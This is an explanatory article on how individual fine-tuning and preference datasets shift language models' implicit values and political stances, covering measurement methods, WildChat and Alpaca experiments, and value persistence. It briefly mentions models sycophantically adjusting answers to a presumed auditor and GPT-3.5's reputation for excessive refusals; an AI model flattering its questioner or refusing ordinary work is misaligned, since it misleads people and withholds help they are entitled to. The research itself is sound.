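# How individual fine-tuning datasets shift a language model's implicit values

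## What a model's implicit values are and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller collections of examples, called fine-tuning datasets, which they choose for purposes such as following instructions, writing Python or refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also change the model in ways the developers didn't intend. For example, the model may side with one camp on immigration more often than before, or put a customer's wishes above a copyright holder's rights, even though nobody chose any of the examples for their views on immigration or copyright. Value drift is a measured change of this kind between two points in training.

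### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary documents. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because anyone can download its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. The resulting base model continues any text it receives in the manner that text suggests.

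Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into something that answers. Developers collect prompts, attach a response to each, and train the model to reproduce the responses. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 went through 2,152,112 such prompts. The training minimises

$$L_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response. Nothing in the expression separates the skill from the rest of the text. If a response solves a scheduling problem and remarks in passing that employers should leave people's weekends alone, training makes the remark more likely along with the solution.

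Preference training follows. Its examples are preference data, pairs of responses to one prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older approach developers train a separate reward model on the pairs and then tune the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises

$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

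Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison with the earlier model. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the differences between the two. If both favour looser immigration rules but the chosen one is better organised, the model learns about organisation and very little about immigration. The value gap is the distance between the values in the two responses. Olmo 3's last training stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training rewards the good ones, such as those that a program can verify.

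The Olmo 3 data mix shows how a model can pick up positions and habits from fine-tuning. The mix includes algebra, Python and 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Three safety datasets supply about 110,000 SFT prompts, 5 per cent of the total, and about 10 per cent of the preference prompts, so the model picks up a habit of refusing in the same run in which it learns to code. Ettinger and colleagues also replaced older completions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the data reflects whatever GPT-4.1 tends to recommend or avoid. For part of the preference data, they took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. This is a sensible shortcut for quality, but it means that training also treats any stance more common in the large model's answers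 as an improvement.

How much each training stage matters probably varies by developer. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models trained with only pretraining and SFT scored similarly to the production models on safety tests. The paper does not extend this finding to other model families.

### Values as patterns in answers

Implicit values are the priorities and positions a model shows in its answers without anyone telling it to hold them. This definition deliberately covers only what appears in the answers. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) similarly define a value as any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. They extracted 3,307 values from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

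*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions that call for a fact, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from those that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" An answer to the second kind takes a stance, which a reader can see and classify. A value is the tendency that researchers infer from many stances on the same topic.

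In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) describe language models as statistical machines with no intention behind the opinions they produce, and warn against reading the results as human-like world views. Others may be more open to the idea that models hold values as people do. The measurements do not depend on who is right, since a user who gets supportive replies half the time instead of a third of the time gets them either way. However, the definition of implicit values does require some regularity in the model's responses. Faulborn and colleagues give a model each political statement along with a version rewritten to express the opposite view, and by their definition, a model that agrees with both has no leaning.

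### Fixed questionnaires

The oldest way to measure such a leaning is to give the model a test made for people. Researchers have relied most on the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum then places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) notes that the weights are not public. The 8 Values test works in much the same way but returns four scores, on axes such as equality versus markets.

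A researcher can let the model write its choice or, as in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), read the probability the model gives to each answer option, which removes the randomness of sampling. Both methods are cheap, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies this kind of test on that ground, because generating free text for its millions of responses would have cost too much.

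Opinion surveys from social science have a better pedigree. Faulborn and colleagues took the political items of the World Values Survey, whose questions survey researchers developed and documented over decades, and built a score that corrects for one common fault. For statements from one side $d$ of the spectrum, let $A$, $D$ and $N$ be the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers. Then

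$$Bias_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}, \qquad Bias_{total} = \frac{Bias_{right} - Bias_{left}}{2}$$

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides, so its total is correctly 0. The Political Compass Test has no such safeguard against uniform answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that a model that always picks the first option scores about +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range.

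### Classifying the stance of free answers

People seldom ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a statement. They ask open-ended questions, and it replies in paragraphs. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built V-PRISM, a set of 550 questions, from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn the prompts into natural questions, then grouped these by meaning into 22 clusters. They kept the 11 clusters on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, removed questions that didn't involve values, and drew 50 at random from each cluster.

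The model under test answers every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then serves as judge. It receives the question, the answer and the topic, and chooses between support, neutral and oppose. The researchers use the probabilities the judge gives to the three labels, so an ambiguous answer can count as 60 per cent supportive. Averaging over answers and questions gives the stance distribution for a topic $T$:

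$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,], \qquad s \in \{support, neutral, oppose\}$$

Two authors checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, on 92 per cent. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched GPT-4o's label on 93.38 per cent of 25,000 answers.

Two numbers then describe how the distribution moves between a checkpoint $t$ (a saved copy of the model during training) and a later one $t'$. Drift magnitude is a plain difference:

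$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that pass before the share of a stance first comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{ext}}{\eta^{total}}$$

where $\eta^{ext}$ is the number of steps until that moment and $\eta^{total}$ the number in the whole stage.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for 1,000 steps on customer-service dialogues, and a researcher tests its views on rent control. The model's five answers to one question get support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.6. The researcher does the same for the other 49 questions, averages the 50 results, and repeats the test at several checkpoints.

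| Step (invented data) | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The drift magnitude is 0.54 − 0.30 = +0.24 for support, −0.20 for neutral and −0.04 for oppose. These three values always sum to zero, so most of the new support came from neutral responses and little from opposing ones. Support peaks at 0.55. If the confidence interval around that peak runs from 0.51 to 0.59, the support share first enters that interval at step 200, and the drift time is 200/1,000 = 0.2.

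Both measures have limitations. Magnitude compares only the stances at the start and end, so it misses a stance that rises and then falls back. Drift time means little when the magnitude is close to zero, because a flat line is already inside the interval at the start. The two measures are informative together, and Bhatia and colleagues used them to show that two everyday instruction datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, shift the same model towards different stances.

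### Ranking values against each other

A stance distribution covers only the topics someone thought to include, so detecting an unexpected shift in priorities requires testing far more values and putting them in conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values of Huang and colleagues and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The language models also wrote variants that favour one value or the other, because a model can often satisfy both when the request is neutral.

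Twelve commercial models answered each request. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus described a response at every point on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a model then matched the real answers to these descriptions. Zhang and colleagues kept the requests on which the twelve models disagreed most and removed near-duplicates, which left 43,960. This selection makes the set sensitive to differences between models but unrepresentative of ordinary conversation, so a large move in this ranking may not be noticeable in everyday use.

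Each request now works as a match between two values, and the one with the higher score wins. For tracking a single model through training, the thousands of fine-grained labels are unwieldy, and researchers have grouped them into 265 broader values. A Bradley-Terry model, the statistical method behind chess ratings, turns the match results into a value ranking. It gives each value $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ (unrelated to the model parameters above) and assumes

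$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* applies the method to the uncondensed list and adds a term for requests whose wording favours one side, so that a value does not rank higher just because of how the requests are worded.

In the same work, GPT-4.1-mini and xAI's Grok-4 both rank "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", two values that matter in fiction writing, but the gap is much larger in Grok-4. In GPT-4.1-mini the strengths are 1.71 and −0.02, and the difference of 1.73 implies that dramatic craft wins about 85 per cent of the time. In Grok-4 they are 3.69 and −3.41, which implies that it wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

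*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* tested this kind of ranking by fitting the strengths on 90 per cent of the requests and predicting the winners in the rest. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a single ordering captures rather little about o4-mini. The method assumes that if value A beats value B and B beats C, then A beats C, and that the order holds across contexts. A model whose priorities depend on the situation will break both assumptions. The strengths are also relative, so the ranking would not change if fine-tuning made a model express every value more weakly by the same amount. Anthropic has since tried a coarser description that compresses thousands of values into a few axes, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour.

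### What can pass for a shift

A before-and-after difference on any of these measures may have nothing to do with values. The best-known alternative cause is the wording of the prompt. When Röttger and colleagues asked one Mistral model how it "perceives" the propositions, instead of asking for its "perspective", its Political Compass position moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Using the same prompt before and after training may not solve the problem, because Kamal and colleagues found that for two of their four models, Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning itself depended on the prompt. It is safer to use several paraphrases, as Faulborn and colleagues did with 30 versions of every statement. The order of the answer options also needs to be varied, because reversing it in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) moved average survey answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

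A prompt's wording also hints at who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a score from a single prompt reflects both the model's default position and how much it adjusts its answer to suit the presumed questioner. Fine-tuning that makes a model more sycophantic could therefore change the score without changing the default position.

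When a model answers in free text, the weak point is the judge that scores the answers. A constant bias in the judge does limited harm, because subtracting the score before training from the score after cancels most of it. Bias is a bigger problem if training changes the style of the answers and the judge scores the new style differently, for example by mistaking a polite opening for support. If the judge agrees with human raters on 92 per cent of 100 answers, that figure has a margin of error of about five points. The remaining errors could also create an apparent drift of several points if those after training all went in the same direction. Human checks both before and after training would detect this better than one check on a pooled sample.

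Refusals can distort all three measures. A model that starts declining sensitive questions gives fewer usable questionnaire answers. In V-PRISM, its measured stance moves towards neutral, because the judge's instructions give the same label to avoiding a position and weighing both sides. In a value ranking, a general rise in refusals lifts every value that refusing serves, and the measured link between rankings and refusal is strong for many models. A researcher who counts refusals separately can check whether any shift remains after excluding them.

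Chance also affects the measurements. A model's answers vary because it samples its words, and training runs produce different models because the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other arbitrary choices, differs between runs. The choice of questions adds error too, since 50 questions are only a sample of what people might ask about a topic. If the support share varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.35 (an invented but plausible figure), the average over 50 questions would have a standard error of about 0.05. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not reduce the error from the choice of questions. Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning makes the measured change more precise, because much of the variation between questions cancels out.

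### Control runs and repeated runs

Even a shift that survives these checks shows only that fine-tuning moved the model. It does not show that this dataset did, because any further training alters a model somewhat. A control run separates the two. The researcher trains a second copy of the same starting model on neutral or matched data, with the same number of steps and the same settings, and subtracts:

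$$\text{effect of the dataset} = M_{target} - M_{control}$$

Kamal and colleagues show what happens when the second term is large. They fine-tuned each of four models on four kinds of task, once with a politically charged dataset and once with a neutral one. On the social axis of the Political Compass Test, Llama 3 moved significantly in three of the four tasks after political text and in all four after neutral text. Without the neutral runs, the shifts after political text would have seemed to come from its political content. However, counting significant shifts doesn't measure their size. In the classification task, the evidence that Gemma moved was much weaker after neutral data (p = 0.04) than after political data (p below 10⁻¹³).

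Researchers should choose the control dataset as carefully as the target dataset, because every dataset contains some stances. If the control is full of refusals, for example, subtracting its effect also subtracts the effect of training on refusals. Ideally, the two datasets match in length, format and the model that wrote the responses, and differ only in the content being tested. A data ablation provides a closer match, because the researcher retrains on the same dataset without the suspect part.

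Repeating the fine-tuning and control runs with several seeds shows whether the difference between them exceeds the noise. In the invented example, suppose three runs on the customer-service data shift support for rent control by 0.24, 0.19 and 0.26, and three control runs shift it by 0.11, 0.06 and 0.13. The averages are 0.23 and 0.10, so the dataset accounts for 0.13, a little over half the shift the first run seemed to show. That difference is more than four times its standard error. Kamal and colleagues tested three seeds on one dataset, found no significant variation, and then trained a single copy per dataset. That check is weak evidence about the other seven datasets.

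Using a second instrument also guards against mistaking a quirk of the test for a tendency of the model. Faulborn and colleagues' eleven models ranked similarly but far from identically on the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey items, with rank correlations of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.6 on cultural ones. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found a wider split. On a Swiss policy questionnaire, 66 models agreed most with left-wing politicians. That pattern did not carry over when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, and two of them rejected nearly all proposals, both progressive and conservative. If fine-tuning on a dataset changes a model's questionnaire score but not its open-ended answers, the finding applies only to questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues recommend keeping claims similarly local and tying them to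 how people will use the model.

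## How WildChat and Alpaca give the same model different stances

Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, and neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca is synthetic. Its makers gave text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers and had it generate thousands more. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models separately on each dataset and measured their stances during training. The WildChat models became more neutral on every topic, while the Alpaca models kept taking sides and mostly shifted slightly further towards support.

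The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. They updated all parameters over three passes through either 255,751 English examples from WildChat or 46,801 from Alpaca, in batches of 128. Training took about 6,000 steps on WildChat and 1,100 on Alpaca. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps for WildChat and every 100 for Alpaca, and asked each one the V-PRISM questions.

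The researchers trained no model on neutral data, so the two datasets act as controls for each other. Comparing them works well for showing that the choice of dataset matters, but less well for measuring how far each model moved from its base. The researchers also added "Response:" to the questions for base models only, to get them to answer, and some of the change between the base and fine-tuned models may come from that.

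### Immigration and ten other topics

On immigration, WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, while support fell by 0.12 and opposition by 0.26. Alpaca raised support by 0.15, lowered opposition by the same amount and raised neutral answers by only 0.01. The model trained on WildChat therefore had a share of neutral answers 0.37 higher than the one trained on Alpaca, and a share of supportive answers 0.27 lower. These differences don't depend on how the base model was prompted.

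When asked whether to "close the gates and stop immigration", the base version of Qwen 3 4B answered no and listed the benefits of immigration. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the model's answer began "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and gave the arguments on both sides. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its answer called the proposal a bad idea and praised the diversity that immigrants bring.

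The table gives the changes for all four models, with averages calculated from the results for each topic.

| Model | WildChat: neutral, immigration | WildChat: neutral, average of 11 topics | Alpaca: support, immigration | Alpaca: support, average of 11 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +0.38 | +0.41 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.36 | +0.41 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.36 | +0.34 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
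| Qwen 3 8B | +0.31 | +0.30 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

WildChat has a large effect in every model. In Llama 3 3B, the share of neutral answers rose by between 0.14 (on racism) and 0.73 (on abortion), so at least 73 per cent of that model's answers on abortion must have been neutral after fine-tuning. Alpaca has a much smaller effect. Support rose on nine of the 11 topics in Llama 3 3B but on only six in Qwen 3 8B, where the average change is small enough to be noise.

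Bhatia and colleagues attribute Alpaca's effect to the agreeable tone of synthetic instruction data, but the results on individual topics only partly fit that explanation. Support for the death penalty fell slightly in all four models, by 0.03 to 0.08, while support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights rose by 0.08 to 0.23. This looks more like a mild liberal lean than a habit of agreeing, although support for religion also rose by about 0.1 in three of the models. Alpaca also raised the share of answers labelled as supporting "racism" in every model, but this result is hard to interpret. The judge had to decide whether each answer supported or opposed "racism", and it may well have counted answers agreeing that racism remains a serious problem as support.

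WildChat's neutral answers also replaced different stances in different models. On immigration, they replaced mostly opposition in Llama 3 3B. Qwen 3 4B gained nearly as many neutral answers, but these replaced mostly support (−0.22, against −0.14 for opposition). The dataset seems to determine where a model ends up, and the model's starting point determines which answers it loses. Two companies could therefore fine-tune different models on the same WildChat data and see the balance between support and opposition move in opposite directions.

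Nearly all the WildChat shifts have a drift time of 0.09, or about 9 per cent of the training steps. Every drift time listed for SFT is roughly a multiple of that number, so 0.09 appears to be the first checkpoint, and the shifts may have been complete even sooner. By that checkpoint, the model had seen about 64,000 examples, a quarter of one pass through the dataset. Alpaca's smaller size does not explain why it failed to produce neutrality, because its models saw about 140,000 examples over three passes, more than twice as many as the WildChat models had seen by that checkpoint. The drift times for the two Llama models match almost entry for entry, which may be a copying error, so the evidence on timing is best treated as coming from three models.

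Qwen 3 4B kept most of its general knowledge after fine-tuning, so the training had not simply damaged the model. It scored 73.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before fine-tuning, 71.3 per cent after WildChat and 69.8 per cent after Alpaca. Later preference training on two popular datasets barely changed the stances, which is consistent with the finding that supervised fine-tuning sets most of Gemini's safety behaviour.

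### The stances in the data

The simplest explanation is that each model copied the stances in its training data. To check this, Bhatia and colleagues used similarity search to find the examples that touch on abortion, immigration and the other test topics among a great many about homework, code and recipes. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a similarity score near 1 marks a close match. The researchers kept examples that scored at least 0.5 and classified their stances much as they had classified the models' answers. Of the sampled examples, 72.3 per cent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive.

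Similarity search can find a question about letting more foreigners settle in a country even if the word "immigration" never appears, but a threshold of 0.5 also lets in loosely related text. The judge would count a summary of the history of border controls among the 72.3 per cent labelled neutral because it takes no side, along with answers that avoid taking a position. Such answers seem to be more common than loosely related text. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62 per cent were in the style of a refusal, which would be about 45 per cent of all relevant examples.

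That may also explain the speed, since a model can learn one opening line instead of a separate position on each of 11 topics. Once it is likely to open by saying it has no personal opinions, a survey of both sides is the natural continuation on any topic. The disclaimer doesn't guarantee neutrality, though. When asked whether schools should teach children about gender identities, the 8B Llama model trained on WildChat disclaimed any opinion and then said that schools have a responsibility to teach this.

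For Alpaca, the stances in the data and the model match less closely. Two-thirds of the relevant examples are supportive, but average support rose by less than a tenth. The base models may already have been supportive on many of these topics, which would leave less room for an increase. With only two datasets, which also differ in many other ways, a match between the stances in the data and the model is suggestive at best.

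### Subject matter or the writer of the responses

WildChat contains political questions from real users, with replies written by GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains mostly tasks, and text-davinci-003 wrote both the tasks and the replies. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 caused the difference in stances, because it had a reputation for refusing too much and avoiding taking sides. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the datasets also differ in their prompts.

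Separating the writer's effect from the subject matter's would take a crossed design. A researcher would have two models with clearly different stances answer the prompts from both datasets, then train a copy of the same base model on each of the four combinations of writer and prompt set. The trained models' stances would group by writer if the stance comes from the writer, and by prompt set if it comes from the subject matter. Two more runs could leave out the examples on contested topics to test whether a model picks up the writer's neutrality on abortion without seeing any of the writer's answers about it.

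Half of the material for this test already exists in *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025), which extends WildChat with responses from more than 50 open models with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters. Feuer and Hegde built the collection to compare models as sources of training data, and their own selection from it outperformed a well-known SFT mix with 40 per cent as many examples. Someone could use the same files to hold WildChat's prompts fixed, vary which model writes the responses, and run V-PRISM on the results.

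Experiments on other data suggest that the choice of teacher, the model that writes the training responses, matters even when the subject has nothing to do with values. *Imprinting* (2026) used 16,364 science and technology questions and three versions of a teacher: the original, one more willing to accept harm, and one more inclined to avoid it. It kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained each student model on a single teacher's correct answers. The students saw identical questions, with no harmful requests or refusals, but this kind of training could still shift their behaviour.

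*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers something closer to the stances discussed here. Teacher models were first trained to favour the opinions of one demographic group or another, and then labelled ordinary task data. Student models trained only on those labels agreed more with their own teacher's group than did students of the opposing teacher. The difference was in the same direction for every task dataset, demographic attribute and student model, though it was smallest in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one of the three students.

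So a writer can pass on a stance through unrelated tasks. But WildChat may not work mainly in this way, because it contains open disclaimers on the topics that V-PRISM tests, and a model can learn those directly. Most likely, the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, and questions from WildChat's users prompted GPT-3.5 to express it. If so, replacing GPT-3.5 with a more opinionated model would change the result a great deal, while removing the political prompts would weaken the effect but might not eliminate it.

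### Whether the imprint survives further training

The stances the model learned from WildChat and Alpaca survived preference training on standard data. Further supervised training is a harder test, and a common one, since companies often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) ran this test on a value they had deliberately instilled. They chose concern for animals partly because ordinary fine-tuning data rarely covers it, which makes the effect of later training easier to interpret.

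The experiment started with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions. One copy trained on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news stories. The documents described institutions that got better results by considering animal welfare, and AI assistants that naturally developed empathy for other species, but they never told the reader to care about animals. The other copy trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both copies then trained on conventional instruction data unrelated to animals.

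The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as how a city might relocate a colony of foxes from a park. A language model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, including minimising harm and noticing effects on animals that the question doesn't mention. The score is the average pass rate over 30 runs.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap (points) |
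|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it shrank to six points after 2,500 unrelated examples and was no longer measurable after 5,000. The initial gap overstates the effect of the document format, because the first copy trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on only 0.19 million.

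The later rows also need careful reading, because ANIMA scores evidently rise when a model gets better at answering questions. Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, the question-and-answer model gained ten points from data unrelated to animals. In a separate test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10.2 to 20.4 per cent after training on 5,000 examples from Alpaca alone. The gap in the last row therefore closed partly because the weaker model got better at answering questions.

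In a controlled experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on 2,700 documents about animal welfare and a control model on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. They then trained both on 5,000 unrelated question-and-answer pairs. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7 per cent on ANIMA and the control 44.8 per cent (p ≈ 0.001), so concern for animals persisted after the 5,000 examples. Both models in the first experiment had trained on material favourable to animals, so its result shows only that documents lost their advantage over questions and answers.

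Still, 55.7 per cent is far below the 76.8 per cent that the document-trained model in the first experiment reached before any further tuning. In their list of contributions, Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe the gains as robust and say they survive conventional fine-tuning. Their numbers support the weaker claim that a modest part of the gains survives a small amount of conventional fine-tuning.

Whether a value survives later training may depend on the training method. In another of their experiments, conventional SFT greatly reduced the scores of document-trained models, but reinforcement learning with an AI system scoring the answers did not. They note that an earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining*, found that values from documents persisted through SFT. They suggest that the order of training explains the disagreement, since that study started from base models and theirs from models that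 could already follow instructions. But their experiment comparing SFT with reinforcement learning also started from a base model, so the explanation doesn't fit it.

The effect also extended to people, whom the documents never mentioned. The animal model's answers showed more compassion towards humans than the urban-density control's, both before and after further tuning. This evidence is weaker because the human test had only 15 questions and some of the lightly tuned models produced some gibberish.

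All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and nobody has yet compared the ANIMA judge with human experts. The experiments also used little data. Five thousand examples is about 0.2 per cent of the SFT prompts used for Olmo 3 Instruct, although a developer who wanted to instil a value would presumably also use more than 2,700 documents.

It is unclear how far this carries over to WildChat. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small set of added parameters, while Bhatia and colleagues updated every parameter on a hundred times as many examples, which should have a more lasting effect. But later training on Alpaca would directly contradict WildChat's neutrality by taking sides on the same topics, whereas Alpaca does not address the animal topics in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment. Training one model on WildChat and then Alpaca, and another in the reverse order, would show whether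 the last dataset determines the model's stance.

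## What preference datasets change after instruction tuning

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers usually train the model again on preference data. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two standard preference datasets only slightly changed the stances a model had after SFT. A later study of Olmo 3 found that this stage considerably reordered the model's values. The results differ partly because the studies measured values differently, and partly because the preference pairs in their datasets favor different values.

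### Three ways to learn from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of the stage:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

This is the same loss as before, written more compactly. The reference model $\pi_{ref}$ is the model after SFT.

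The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model has to move. Suppose training continues until the two implicit rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $\beta = 0.9$, a factor of 3 is enough. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the model drift far from its SFT version, and a high $\beta$ holds it close. (The factor of 22,000 is less dramatic than it sounds, because it applies to whole responses. Over 200 tokens it comes to about 5 per cent per token.)

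Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older approach, with a separate reward model. The language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where $r$ is the score and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the SFT model. PPO can reinforce only what the model actually writes. If a model never argues against immigration, the reward model never gets such an answer to score.

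Simple preference optimization (SimPO) learns directly from the pairs, as DPO does, but drops the reference model:

$$L_{SimPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

It divides each response's log-probability by its length and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin $\gamma$. Once a pair exceeds this margin, it contributes less and less to training.

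### Small shifts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF

Bhatia and colleagues applied all three methods to the models they had fine-tuned on WildChat and Alpaca. They used 60,908 pairs from each of two public datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In HH-RLHF, people judged which of two responses was more helpful or less harmful.

They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, and for DPO this is about right. On immigration, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the share of neutral answers by 0.12 and raised opposition by 0.10, whereas SFT on WildChat had raised the neutral share by 0.31 to 0.38. SimPO moved stances more, raising support for climate action by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal. The neutral share also fell by 0.05 to 0.24 under every method on all three topics they tabulate. That looks like a small but real loss of neutrality,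 but only a control run could show whether the content of UltraFeedback caused it.

They attribute the small shifts to a small value gap between the two responses in each pair. They classified the stance of each response and measured the distance between the two stance distributions. The distance is 0 when both responses take the same stance and about 1.41 when one fully supports a position and the other fully opposes it. For most pairs in both datasets, it was close to 0. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and style, so training on them taught the model about those features.

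### Pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs with a large value gap to test whether the data or the methods were responsible. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. On how to handle violent criminals, one response called the death penalty just and necessary, and the other opposed it as irreversible. They trained models once with the supporting responses labelled as chosen and once with the labels reversed.

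The table shows how much the share of the chosen stance changed in models that had gone through SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the average of the results for the 11 topics.

| Method | Llama 3 3B, support chosen | Llama 3 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen 3 4B, support chosen | Qwen 3 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
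| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO can change a model's stances when the two responses in each pair take different stances. On immigration, it raised Llama 3 3B's support by 0.53 with one set of labels and its opposition by 0.46 with the other. (The main text of *Value Drifts* gives the 0.46 as a change in support, but the full results list it under opposition.) On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90.

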